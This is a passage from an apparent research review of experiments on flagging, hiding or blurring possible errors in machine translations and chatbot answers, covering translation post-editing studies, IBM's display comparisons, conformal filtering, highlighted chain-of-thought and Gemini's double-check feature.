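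A simpler explanation for the Dutch result is that one translator edited unusually heavily. The published breakdown by speed implies that one of the three Dutch translators without highlights changed 19% of the biomedical text and 32% of the social media text. The other two averaged 6% and about 13%, close to the 8–9% and 10–13% in the groups with highlights. If that one translator is excluded, there is little sign that highlights reduced editing. The Italian increase is harder to dismiss, because all three Italian translators without highlights changed less than the average of every highlighted group on both kinds of text.

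### Errors left in the finished translations

More editing does not necessarily improve the text. Without relying on the highlights, the graders marked errors in a random sample of 148 segments, most of them a sentence or two long. Accuracy errors include mistranslations, additions and omissions, so they are the closest equivalent to hallucinations.

| Version | Italian: all errors | Italian: accuracy errors | Dutch: all errors | Dutch: accuracy errors |
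|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, unedited | 150 | 57 | 134 | 72 |
| Edited without highlights | 98 | 29 | 101 | 51 |
| Human-made highlights | 44 | 18 | 120 | 63 |
| Model uncertainty | 119 | 52 | 84 | 53 |
| Trained detector | 99 | 46 | 134 | 59 |

The counts for edited text are averages over three translators. Translators given human-made highlights left far fewer errors in Italian than those given text without highlights, but somewhat more in Dutch. Those given automatic highlights from either source left no fewer accuracy errors than those without highlights in either language. In Dutch, the group with the trained detector left as many errors in total as the unedited translation contained, mainly because the graders found more style problems.

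The graders also scored each segment from 0 to 100, and editing raised these scores greatly under every display. Translations of social media posts seemed worse when edited without highlights, but the differences were small.

### Thirteen planted errors

The researchers also inserted 13 serious errors into the translations, the same ones in both languages. One turned a finding of no significant differences into a finding of significant differences. Others swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms or replaced a term with a wrong one.

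Translators corrected 44% of these errors without highlights, 63% with human-made highlights and 60% with highlights from each automatic source. These results are more favourable than the general error counts, perhaps because a reversed finding or a wrong number is clearly a mistake once someone looks at it.

The published correction rates combine Italian and Dutch, but some errors were highlighted in only one language. The rates therefore separate flagged from unflagged errors only where a source of highlights marked an error in both languages or in neither.

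| Planted errors | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty: all 13, flagged in both languages | 44% | 60% |
| Trained detector: 6 flagged in both | 61% | 78% |
| Trained detector: 3 flagged in neither | 39% | 36% |
| Human-made: 4 flagged in both | 63% | 79% |
| Human-made: 1 flagged in neither | 0% | 58% |

Flags raised the catch rate by about 16 percentage points in all three comparisons. For errors that the trained detector missed, the average catch rate hardly changed, so there is no clear sign that translators neglected unmarked text. But three errors and six translators are too few to rule out such neglect, and the individual results vary widely. For example, the trained detector missed an added phrase. All six translators without highlights fixed it, compared with three of the six who used the detector.

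The human-made highlights missed one error, a corrupted acronym. No translator working without highlights fixed it, but more than half of those with human-made highlights did. Another corrupted acronym in the same segment was highlighted in Dutch, which may have drawn attention to both.

Translators also left many flagged errors in place. Highlights based on model uncertainty marked the missing negation in both languages, yet only two of the six translators who saw them restored it, compared with three of six who had no highlights. The translators could see the correct meaning in the English text.

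The translators' opinions of the highlights were mostly negative. They considered the highlights, including the human-made ones, reasonably accurate but not useful for improving speed or quality. Most said the highlights had not influenced their edits or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several found the highlights distracting because they often marked correct text. Some said they had ignored the highlights and checked every sentence because some errors had gone unmarked, which may be why attention to unmarked text did not clearly drop. Only one person with human-made highlights said they made editing faster and easier.

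### Would more accurate highlights help?

*QE4PE* concludes that detector accuracy may not be the main limit on how useful highlights are. Human-made highlights matched professional judgement much better than automatic ones did, but translators rated them no better and corrected only slightly more planted errors with them. If that is right, better detectors alone will not help translators much. Translators may also need suggested corrections or a reason for each flag.

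The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Each figure for a language and display comes from three people, so one careful or careless translator can change it substantially, as the active Dutch editor did. The study balanced the groups by speed, but this did not make them equally thorough. The Italian error counts are also evidence against the conclusion, since translators with human-made highlights left fewer than half as many errors as those with highlights from either automatic source.

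The human-made highlights missed some of the planted errors. They covered 11 of the 13 in Dutch but only 5 in Italian, because a word was highlighted only if at least two of the three earlier editors had changed it. The highlights based on model uncertainty covered all 13 in both languages. The similar correction rates therefore leave open whether perfect highlights would work better than automatic ones.

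Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) varied the accuracy of the highlighting in an earlier experiment, *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*. Sixteen professional translators and one student edited 32 segments of Wikipedia text translated from English into German. The display coloured likely errors red and all other words green. Some colours came from a real detector with an F1 of 63.5%. For the rest, the researchers started with correct labels and changed some to simulate detectors with F1 scores of 75%, 85% and 95%.

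Translators rated the real detector's helpfulness at 1.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, and the simulated detectors at 3.25, 7 and 8. With more accurate highlighting, they also worked faster and their final text was closer to a reference translation, although the difference in speed between the 85% and 95% detectors was not significant. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that a detector needs an F1 of at least 80% to help.

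That threshold is only an estimate between the 75% and 85% levels. No one edited text without colours, so the experiment cannot show whether even the best colours work better than none. The quality measure also favoured accurate colours, because they marked where the machine translation differed from the reference, and the researchers scored the edited text by how close it came to that same reference. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge this and call for human grading.

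Translators preferred varying shades of red and green to two plain colours when the detector was accurate. But in the simulated versions, the researchers had chosen the shades at random within each colour, so the variation in shade gave no information about how likely an error was.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile if a detector's accuracy depends partly on whose corrections are treated as correct. A detector could score well against one translator's edits and still highlight many words that another would leave alone. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, 2025) warn that testing detectors against a single annotator gives fragile results. They also found that trained detectors struggled where the human labels were uncertain.

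Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric-as-Experts* that giving language models a longer list of error types improved coverage but produced more false alarms. Their method, which chooses a different list for each translation, improved F1.

### Readers who cannot judge the translation

Professional translators understand both texts, so they can reject a bad flag, but many people who use machine translation cannot. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that people who did not know both languages relied too much on imperfect translations, but that seeing the effects of errors made users reconsider relying on translations in future.

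Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested what might help such readers. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. Participants read English COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish translation and decided whether the translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed review by a bilingual person. They judged each of 20 translations twice, first without help and then with one of four kinds of help.

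The first kind was highlights from XCOMET-XXL, the trained detector in *QE4PE*, with colours for minor, major and critical errors. If it found no errors, a message said that the AI had not detected any. The second was a short written assessment by the language model Llama 3. The third was a back-translation of the Spanish into English by Google Translate. The last was a table of questions about the guidance, with answers from the original English beside answers from the back-translation.

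Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten in need of review. The last two columns of the table cover only translations that participants had at first judged safe to share.

| Help | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Bad translations then sent for review | Good translations then sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 29 of 95 (31%) | 20 of 133 (15%) |
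| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 45 of 85 (53%) | 31 of 131 (24%) |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 37 of 89 (42%) | 10 of 125 (8%) |
| Questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 39 of 83 (47%) | 16 of 139 (12%) |

Accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points with highlights, 5.9 with explanations, and roughly twice as much with back-translations and question tables. Highlights were the only kind of help whose gain was not significant, though it was nearly as large as the gain from explanations. Final accuracy was significantly higher with question tables than with highlights, but the question-table group also started out more accurate, so comparing gains is fairer.

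The larger weakness of highlights was that when people had approved a bad translation, highlights changed their minds less than a third of the time. Explanations changed their minds more often but also led them to reject more good translations. Back-translations helped people catch more bad translations than highlights did and led to fewer unnecessary reviews.

People who saw highlights also gave them the lowest ratings for helpfulness and reported the most mental effort. One complained that the highlights did not show what the Spanish words meant. Another wrote that someone without Spanish "can't even judge how wrong/right the error detection is". Others liked knowing where to look, but readers who knew no Spanish could do little once they had looked. A back-translation gave them two English texts that they could compare themselves.

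Ki and colleagues do not report how well the highlights separated good translations from bad ones, so some of the poor result may reflect the detector's mistakes rather than readers' poor judgment. Most of the errors were artificial, and each group had only about 18 people. Back-translation has had mixed results in other experiments. Ki and colleagues cite one in which it made people more confident without improving their decisions, and another in which it helped physicians find critical errors better than quality scores did.

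A flag can still help readers who cannot verify it if they can pass the text to someone who can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all translations are bad and that a detector flags 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. A reader who doesn't understand Spanish cannot tell which flags are false alarms, and would make the right decision 75% of the time by sending every flagged translation for review. A bilingual reader who checks only the flagged translations and judges them perfectly would be right 90% of the time, and could do better by checking the others too. Detector accuracy therefore limits the first reader much more than the second, even if it is not the main obstacle for professional translators.

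## IBM's comparisons: colouring every phrase, colouring only suspect ones, or removing them

An interface that has a score for every part of an answer can colour all of it, colour only the doubtful parts, or leave the doubtful parts out. Researchers at IBM compared these options in three experiments with the company's employees. In the first two, participants gave their opinions of different colour schemes. The third also tested whether participants could tell true statements from false ones.

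### Six ways to show the same scores

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 104 employees each. In the first, everyone read the same short answer about which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom, along with a Wikipedia passage that they had to assume was accurate. The researchers wrote the answer themselves and made about half of it wrong. A workshop paper on the same experiment, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024), prints the answer in full.

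The answer swapped the release years of *The Fighting Temptations* (2003) and *Austin Powers in Goldmember* (2002). It described *Goldmember*, a comedy, as a documentary. It also listed Missy Elliott and Foxxy Cleopatra as co-stars, but according to the Wikipedia passage, Missy Elliott performed on a single from the soundtrack and Foxxy Cleopatra is the character Beyoncé played.

Participants first saw the answer without marks, then with its parts scored from 0 (red) to 1 (green). The researchers had assigned these scores by hand after comparing the answer with the passage. Full colouring marked every part of the answer, while partial colouring marked only the parts that scored below 0.5. The last display underlined each part in colour and printed its score beside it.

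Each display came in two versions, one that scored single terms and one that scored phrases. In the phrase version, one wrong term lowered the score of the whole phrase, so a correct film title could get a worse colour because the wrong word "documentary" was next to it. Full colouring also turns everything that scores well green, which suggests to readers that it is correct.

Each participant in the second experiment saw either a medical question or a human resources question. The researchers took accurate answers from a language model and edited errors into them. A program then scored each term or phrase by how close it was in meaning to the accurate original. Like the handmade scores, these relied on someone already knowing the right answer, whereas a real detector has no accurate version to compare with.

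The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column shows how people in the second experiment ranked all seven displays, with 1 as the best. Ratings in bold differ significantly from those for plain text.

| Display | Trust, first | Trust, second | Ease of checking, first | Ease of checking, second | Rank, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 | 5.14 |
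| Phrases, full colouring | **3.31** | **3.67** | **4.74** | 5.03 | 2.56 |
| Phrases, partial colouring | **3.22** | **3.38** | 4.53 | 4.58 | 3.62 |
| Phrases, numbers | **3.21** | **3.55** | 4.38 | 4.51 | 3.56 |
| Terms, full colouring | **3.62** | **3.34** | **4.72** | **4.23** | 3.94 |
| Terms, partial colouring | **3.49** | **3.18** | **4.88** | 4.44 | 4.02 |
| Terms, numbers | **3.54** | 2.94 | 4.32 | **3.57** | 5.16 |

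In the second experiment, people significantly preferred full colouring of phrases to every other display. Full colouring also had the best average rank in the first experiment, but its lead over the other marked displays was not significant. When asked about the size of the marks, 53% preferred phrases and 27% preferred single terms.

Full colouring has a smaller advantage over partial colouring in the ratings. In the first experiment, the two were almost equal on trust and ease of checking. In the second, full colouring averaged 3.50 for trust across terms and phrases, and partial colouring averaged 3.28.

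Whether marking terms or phrases works better seems to depend on the text. Trust was higher with marked terms than with marked phrases in the first experiment (3.54 against 3.25) but lower in the second (3.15 against 3.53). The reason for the reversal is unclear, because both the topics and the scoring method changed between experiments.

The evidence that colours make checking easier is weaker than the evidence that people like them. Three of the six displays improved ratings for ease of checking in the first experiment. None did in the second, and two of the displays that marked single terms made checking seem harder. Do and colleagues suggest that clutter may be the cause, because the Beyoncé answer had only 10 marked terms, while the medical answer had 17 and the human resources answer had 39. One participant in the second experiment complained that the numbers made the text hard to read.

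All of these figures record participants' opinions. Nobody had to find an error, so the experiments did not measure how many errors people catch. This design could hardly have measured that, because each person saw the same answer seven times and the first coloured version showed where the errors were. The scores contained no deliberate mistakes, so participants never faced a detector that had misjudged a claim. Participants preferred the fullest display, but this is weak evidence that it works best, since people in the experiment by Kamei's team also preferred the richest display even though the added detail no longer improved accuracy.

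### Who trusted the AI more, and who trusted it less

Trust rose even though the marks showed that much of the answer was wrong. People reported how much they trusted the AI system that had produced the answer, and many may have given it credit for pointing out its own mistakes.

In the 2024 paper, Do and colleagues examined this by dividing participants by how accurate they had rated the plain answer. The 87 people who had rated it 4 or below started with low trust and gained trust once they saw the scores, while the 17 who had rated it 5 or above started with higher trust and lost some. The second experiment produced the same pattern, with groups of 91 and 13.

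The researchers think people in the larger group had already noticed errors and were pleased that the scores matched their judgment, while people in the smaller group discovered errors they had missed. If so, the scores moved trust in a sensible direction in both groups. A designer could reasonably count that as a success even if average trust had not changed.

But nobody asked participants which errors they had noticed. The larger group also included people who rated the answer at exactly 4, the midpoint, which is a fair judgement of a text that is half wrong. Part of the pattern may be statistical, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, whatever they see in between. The two groups would probably have moved closer together even without scores. The groups were also very small, with 17 and 13 people.

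The split may help explain why highlights had the opposite effect in Li and Aral's much larger experiment, where they lowered trust in AI search answers. Participants had no reference passage beside the answer, and most of the answers had no glaring faults, so many people, like IBM's smaller group, probably began by believing what they read. The highlights significantly lowered trust in answers about inflation, taxes, healthcare, vaccines and climate change, but not in answers about gun control, police oversight, immigration or jobs lost to AI.

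Another possible explanation is the order of the displays. IBM's participants all saw plain text first and could judge each coloured version as an improvement on it. Li and Aral assigned people to either plain or highlighted answers, so most had no other version to compare theirs with. In both experiments, marking both doubtful and reliable text produced at least as much trust as marking doubtful text alone.

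The 2024 paper also tested two ways of linking the answer to its source. One added reference numbers to the answer, and the other highlighted the relevant parts of the Wikipedia passage. Trust rose from 2.63 to 3.40 with the reference numbers and to 3.23 with the highlights. Ratings for ease of checking fell from 4.29 to 3.81 for both versions, and some participants said they felt overwhelmed. People still preferred both versions to plain text.

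These links did not distinguish true claims from false ones. The numbers after the names of the supposed co-stars led to sentences that mention Missy Elliott and Foxxy Cleopatra, but neither sentence says that they starred alongside Beyoncé. A reader could discover the error by following the numbers, but their presence alone was no reason to trust the answer more.

### Deleting suspect claims or making them vague

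Some of the programmers who tested highlighted code thought a tool should not show suspected mistakes at all. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) cites that objection as one reason for testing alternatives. Another reason is the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that people in a cooperative conversation should not say what they believe to be false.

Do and Geyer assigned each of 148 IBM employees to one of five displays, with 27 to 33 people in each group. In their example sentence below, the suspect part is the move to Paris in 1950.

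| Display | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Plain text | He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950. |
| Suspect text highlighted | The same sentence, with the move to Paris in orange |
| Reliable text highlighted | The same sentence, with the architecture studies in blue |
| Suspect text removed | He studied architecture [..] |
| Suspect text made vague | He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s. |

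Participants imagined they were journalists writing about people they had never heard of. Each participant read four ChatGPT-written biographies from a set of eight, each with a link to its subject's Wikipedia page. The biographies came from a public dataset in which human annotators had labelled every claim as true or false. Each biography contained 34 claims on average, and 43% of the claims were false.

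For the vague version, IBM's Granite model rewrote each false fact in less precise terms and merged the results into sentences. The researchers then corrected its output by hand. A typical edit would change "in New York" to "in the US", or "in 2004" to "in the 2000s".

After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct. The researchers had picked each statement at random from the true and false claims in ChatGPT's original text. The first row of the table gives the share of these judgements that were right.

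| Average result | Plain text | Suspect highlighted | Reliable highlighted | Suspect removed | Suspect made vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
| Opened the Wikipedia link | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Correctness of the answer (1 to 5) | 3.15 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
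| Completeness of the answer (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.39 | 3.61 | 3.07 | 3.43 |
| "I understood when answers might be wrong" (1 to 5) | 3.26 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.12 | 2.97 |

Appropriate reliance was significantly lower when suspect text was highlighted than when it was removed or made vague. No other difference on this measure was significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that highlighting was worse than plain text. Do and Geyer conclude that hiding suspect claims calibrated trust better than plain text did, but on this measure they showed only that it worked better than highlighting.

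The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 8 points for the 12-point gap between plain text and highlighted suspect text, so the true effect could be close to zero or more than twice the measured gap. The fall in link use from 58% to 37% has a standard error of about 12 points, and link use did not differ significantly across the five displays.

Trust and correctness ratings were significantly higher when suspect text was removed or made vague than with any other display. Trust was almost the same with suspect text highlighted (3.23) as with plain text (3.22). This is another reason to suspect that trust rose in the earlier IBM experiments partly because the same people had just seen the plain version.

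### Why did people do so badly with correct flags?

The 66% is surprising because the highlights came from the same labels that the researchers used to mark the judgements. A participant who rejected every statement that appeared in orange and accepted the rest would have been right almost every time without opening Wikipedia.

Participants accepted false statements significantly more often when suspect text was highlighted than when the text was vague. Some may have taken orange to mean "uncertain" and decided that the claim was probably true anyway. Since nearly half the facts were in orange, they may also have doubted that all the orange ones were wrong. The highlighting doesn't seem to have prompted participants to check the source, whereas the car shoppers often queried a red figure again.

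Removal needed no such interpretation from the reader. It also made the task easier because false statements, which looked like any other fact in the plain biography, were now absent. A reader who accepted what the biography said and rejected what it left out would have scored close to 100%. The vague version gave a similar hint, because a precise date in the question no longer matched a precise date in the text.

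Readers cannot be misled by a false claim that has been removed, but this benefit depends on how accurate the labels are. In this experiment, human annotators had checked every fact, so removal took out essentially all the false claims and no true ones. Do and Geyer acknowledge that a real detector might hide correct information.

Readers were also poorly placed to notice what was missing, since they rated their familiarity with the people in the biographies at 1.05 out of 5. On average, they rated completeness lowest when suspect text was removed, but the differences were not significant. Do and Geyer suggest that people who knew the subject might have been less satisfied.

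### What removal costs when half the flags are wrong

The 40-claim text from the beginning of this report shows what happens with a weaker detector. It contained 34 true claims and 6 false ones, and the detector flagged 4 of each. Suppose a reader judges three out of four flagged claims correctly, deletes those that seem false and leaves the unmarked text alone.

| Treatment | True claims kept | False claims left |
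|---|---|---|
| No flags, no changes | 34 | 6 |
| Software removes all flagged claims | 30 | 2 |
| Reader decides on each flag | 33 | 3 |

Removing suspect phrases leaves one fewer false claim than relying on the reader, but it also removes three more true ones. Which result is better depends on the use. In a list of possible drug interactions, losing three true claims could be much worse than keeping one false one. In a press release, keeping the false claim might be worse.

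With a perfect detector, removal would clearly be better. It would keep all 34 true claims and leave no false ones, while the same reader would leave an average of 1.5 false claims in the text. The IBM experiment tested removal under essentially these conditions.

A simple rule describes when removing a flagged claim is better than leaving it in unmarked. If p is the detector's precision, removal pays when

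p × harm of a false claim > (1 − p) × value of a true claim.

At a precision of 50%, removing flagged claims helps only if a false claim does more harm than a true claim does good. At 47%, the precision in the audit of answers about heart treatment, the harm must be at least 1.13 times the good. This rule treats all claims as equally important, but the most specific claims may be both the most useful and the most likely to be flagged.

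Removal also makes the detector's mistakes harder to correct. A reader who knows the subject can recognise that the four true claims are correct when they are highlighted, but after removal would have to notice that something was missing and find it again. The two false claims that the detector missed remain in either case, but after removal the text no longer marks any claim as doubtful.

### Automatic removal in practice

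Other researchers have measured how much text disappears when software decides what to remove. Conformal filtering, a statistical method, breaks an answer into single claims, scores each for how well the evidence seems to support it, and deletes every claim that scores below a cut-off. Researchers set the cut-off by scoring practice answers whose claims they have already labelled as supported or unsupported. If the target is 95%, for example, they choose a cut-off high enough that at least 95% of new answers should contain no unsupported claims after filtering.

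Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied the method to answers by GPT-6 Luna and the older, smaller Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of questions. At the 95% target, the method kept between 11% and 43% of the claims, and only 17% to 60% of the answers had any claims left. An empty answer counts as fully supported, so the method can meet its target by removing every claim.

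The largest loss of answers came with GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Before filtering, 65% of its answers contained only supported claims. Filtering raised that share to 89% of the remaining answers, but left 83% of the questions without an answer. Only about 15% of all the questions (89% of the remaining 17%) therefore received a fully supported answer.

These losses are partly due to the set-up, because Rehman and Yeh used only 30 practice answers at a time. With so few, the 95% target puts the cut-off at the highest score any unsupported claim received in them, so one high-scoring false claim can cause most of the text in every later answer to be deleted. The scores also measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved passages, and a false claim can closely resemble the passage it contradicts. A better detector should delete fewer true claims.

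Lower targets remove fewer claims. For a related system with two older models, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 20% to 60% of claims survived at a 90% target and 4% to 31% at a 95% target.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included biographies from the benchmark IBM used. It too found that strict filtering often left empty or uninformative answers. The statistical guarantee also failed when the practice answers differed too much from the material in actual use, which is a serious limitation for a general-purpose chatbot.

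### Vague claims keep more information

Making a claim vaguer is a compromise. If an answer dates Marie Curie's physics prize to 1901, changing the date to "the early 1900s" makes the sentence true. If the answer gives the correct date, 1903, and the detector wrongly flags it, the same change loses some detail but keeps the claim.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, compared making doubtful claims vaguer with deleting them when the flags were imperfect. In their method, a language model rates its confidence in each claim and writes several increasingly vague versions of the doubtful ones. The software keeps the most specific version that passes a chosen confidence threshold, or deletes the claim if none passes.

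To compare the methods fairly, the researchers estimated how much information each one kept. A claim carries more information if it fits fewer people or things, so "born in London" counts for more than "born in England". When both methods kept the same amount of information, the vague text generally contained a smaller share of unsupported claims. Averaged over five models, its error measure was 21% lower for biographies and 13% lower for questions on other subjects.

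An answer can be so vague that it is hard to fault but gives the reader no information. When the researchers tried the method on personal advice, one answer about a friend who had stopped replying included the sentence "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion."

The value of making an answer vaguer also depends on how often the original is wrong. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether the original or the vaguer answer would be more useful. The vaguer answer won 58 of 100 comparisons, lost 21 and tied 21. But for answers by GPT-5.2, which made the fewest errors of the five models, it won only 3 of 20 and lost 12. In many of the losses, both answers seemed about equally correct and the original gave more detail. A human annotator agreed with the AI's majority verdict on 25 of the 30 pairs they both judged, though neither had to use the answers for a task.

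As models improve, then, blurring doubtful claims may become less worthwhile unless detectors improve too.

### Is it acceptable to hide what the model got wrong?

The main objection to removal is that it makes an unreliable model look reliable. In Do and Geyer's experiment, people trusted the system more after the researchers removed or blurred the 43% of facts that were false. The edited biographies deserved that trust, but the model that wrote them had not improved. Readers who gave the same trust to an unfiltered answer, or to one on a subject where the detector works badly, would be trusting it too much.

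The ratings offer some support for this worry. People rated their understanding of when the answers might be wrong highest when the display highlighted suspect text (3.69) and lowest when it made that text vague (2.97). However, the differences between the five displays were not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

The removed version at least shows readers that something is missing. In interviews before the experiment, most of the six employees preferred to mark each gap with "[..]", and one explained that readers ought to know about the removal because the remaining parts might not fit together. Readers of the vague version cannot tell whether "in the 1950s" reflects a doubtful date or a writer who saw no need to be precise. Goren and colleagues recommend telling readers when software has made a text vaguer, and warn against treating the result as independently verified.

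In reply, Do and Geyer argue that highlighting did not deliver the benefits people expect from transparency. It did not significantly improve participants' reported understanding of the system or make them open the source more often. They also argue that trust is worth building when a tool helps people finish a task accurately with less checking, as in their journalism scenario.

They say their argument for hiding text does not apply to flawed or biased systems, or to high-stakes decisions that people need to oversee. They add that medical research may need precise statements and that a programmer may want to see the code most likely to be wrong. A detector whose flags are wrong half the time is a flawed system, so the argument applies mainly to detectors much better than most of those described so far.

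As a compromise, Do and Geyer suggest hiding suspect text but letting readers reveal it by moving the mouse over the answer. This would protect people who only skim and let experts recover true claims that the detector had hidden. The option to reveal text would help only readers who used it, and the researchers have not tested how many would.

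## Marks that vouch for text: highlighted evidence and Gemini's double-check

Removing suspect claims suggests to readers that whatever remains is sound, and a vouching mark makes that suggestion explicit. The car-shopping tool had green figures and the Accenture drafts had purple terms, but neither experiment showed what readers do with a false statement marked this way.

### Coloured evidence in step-by-step answers

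In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) measured how often readers accept wrong answers when the facts used in them are highlighted. HoT stands for Highlighted Chain of Thought, where a chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer. The model first repeats the question, putting numbered tags around the facts it identifies as important, then writes its solution with the same tags around the phrases that use those facts. A program turns the tags into colours, so each tagged phrase in the solution has the same colour as its source in the question.

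The colour shows where a fact came from, but not whether the model used it properly. Readers accepted wrong answers to two questions in which the model had highlighted facts. In one, a music festival costs 420, a youth club will pay a fifth of that (84), and the organiser has 90, so the organiser still needs 246. The model highlighted the right facts and worked out the 84, but then subtracted only the 90 and answered 330. The other question asked how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted two and missed a third, which was uncoloured in the passage.

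The researchers recruited 63 undergraduate and graduate students and randomly assigned each to see AI answers with or without colours. Each student judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions, drawn from a pool of 120, half of which were wrong. Students had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

| Result | With colours | Without colours |
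|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Correct answers judged correct | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with colours worked about a quarter faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without colours. The colours made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to accept answers in general. Students without colours accepted correct answers 51 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while students with colours accepted them only 39 points more often.

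The harm is better established than the benefit. The 17-point drop on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors, while the 6-point gain on correct answers is about 0.9 and could easily be chance. These estimates assume that the two groups were about equal in size and that the published standard deviations describe variation between students.

Nguyen and colleagues recorded an answer as judged wrong whenever a student ran out of time, which complicates the comparison. Students without colours were slower and probably ran out of time more often, which would make them look better at rejecting wrong answers and worse at accepting correct ones. If extra timeouts explained the whole difference on correct answers, they would have affected about 7% of judgements. The same rate on wrong answers would explain only about 3 of the 17 points of difference there, though the rule could explain more if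 students ran out of time mainly on wrong answers.

### Does the gain on correct answers make up for it?

The researchers argue that colours still help overall because models are usually right. They estimate a reader's accuracy as

m × accuracy on correct answers + (1 − m) × accuracy on wrong answers,

where m is the share of answers the model gets right. With the figures above, colours raise the reader's accuracy only if m is above about 75%. Across 17 sets of test questions, they estimate an average gain of 3.3 percentage points. On SpartQA, a set of spatial reasoning questions that the models often got wrong, they estimate a loss for all five models.

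This measure is a poor guide to whether colours make checking more useful. If a model is right 90% of the time, the formula gives about 82% accuracy with colours and 78% without. A reader who accepted every answer without looking would score 90% but catch no errors. Of the ten wrong answers in every 100, readers would accept an average of 4.5 with colours and 2.8 without. Whether the time saved justifies the extra missed errors depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

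Writing the tags also improved the models' answers. Average accuracy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points on most types of task, and by 11 on problems with an unusual condition that models tend to overlook. The reader experiment did not capture this benefit, because both groups judged the same answers. A developer could therefore have the model write the tags but hide them from readers, which should keep the accuracy gain without encouraging readers to accept errors.

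### Shading the colours by confidence

As a possible remedy, Nguyen and colleagues suggest making doubtful tags fainter. They had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate its confidence in each tag in 240 answers, half of them wrong.

| Confidence in the tag | Tags in correct answers | Tags in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 79.2% | 73.0% |
| Medium | 14.8% | 13.2% |
| Low | 6.0% | 13.8% |

A model did this check, and no readers were tested. Low-confidence tags were more than twice as common in wrong answers, which is promising, but nearly three-quarters of the tags in wrong answers would still have had the strongest colour. If correct and wrong answers are equally common and contain equally many tags, a strongly coloured tag has a 52% chance of belonging to a correct answer, and a faint tag has a 70% chance of belonging to a wrong one. If the model is instead right 90% of the time, the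 chance that a faint tag belongs to a wrong answer falls to about 20%.

Gemini rated whether each tag marked an important fact and whether the tagged phrase in the solution matched the one in the question, not whether the solution was correct. The festival solution could still get high ratings throughout, because its mistake was a missing subtraction. Shading could even backfire if readers took a strong colour as further reassurance. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio's team, shading words by token probability did not make people better at rejecting wrong answers.

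### Google's double-check button

In September 2023, Google introduced marks that vouch for text to the general public in its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini. Pinsky (2023) announced in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* that users could click a "G" icon to have Bard search the web for content to support its answer. They could then click highlighted phrases to see supporting or contradicting information.

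A journalist tried the feature for Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself*. When he asked about Radiohead, many sentences in the answer turned green, and these matched what he knew. A sentence crediting the band with six Grammys and nine Brit Awards turned orange (he called it brown) to show that Google's search had found contradictory information. Radiohead had never won a Brit. He noted that users often still had to open the cited pages to make sure Bard had interpreted them correctly. A Google product director told him that Bard did not run the check automatically because many answers, such as poems and draft emails, did not need it.

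Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, a help page from 2024, defined the colours as follows.

| Colour | What Google said it meant |
|---|---|
| Green | Search found content that is likely similar to the statement |
| Orange | Search found content that is likely different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There is not enough information to evaluate the statement, or it is not meant as a fact |

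Each colour is easy to misread. Green means that a similar statement exists online, which doesn't show that the statement is true, and the linked page is not necessarily the one Gemini used. Orange means either that the search found content contradicting the claim or that it found nothing about it. The Platformer journalist took orange to indicate a likely mistake, which is reasonable when the claim is contradicted but less so when the search found nothing. In 2025, Google's safety website described the feature as "Built-in fact checking", which implies more than a search for similar content.

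Missing colour had the widest range of meanings. Uncoloured text could be an opinion, a factual claim that Google could not evaluate, or material that the check had skipped. The check skipped code and tables, so if Gemini put a comparison of prices or dates in a table, none of those figures were checked. *Google Gemini*, an entry in Microsoft's library of design examples, says the interface listed the steps of the check and finished with "Check completed". A user who saw that message could easily have assumed that the check had covered the whole answer.

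### What uncoloured text means with three states

With most of the detectors described so far, an unflagged span has passed some kind of test, but a claim left uncoloured under Google's three-state system may never have been tested. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a text with 40 claims, 6 of them false, a checker can evaluate only half of the claims, errors are equally common in both halves, and the checker makes some mistakes.

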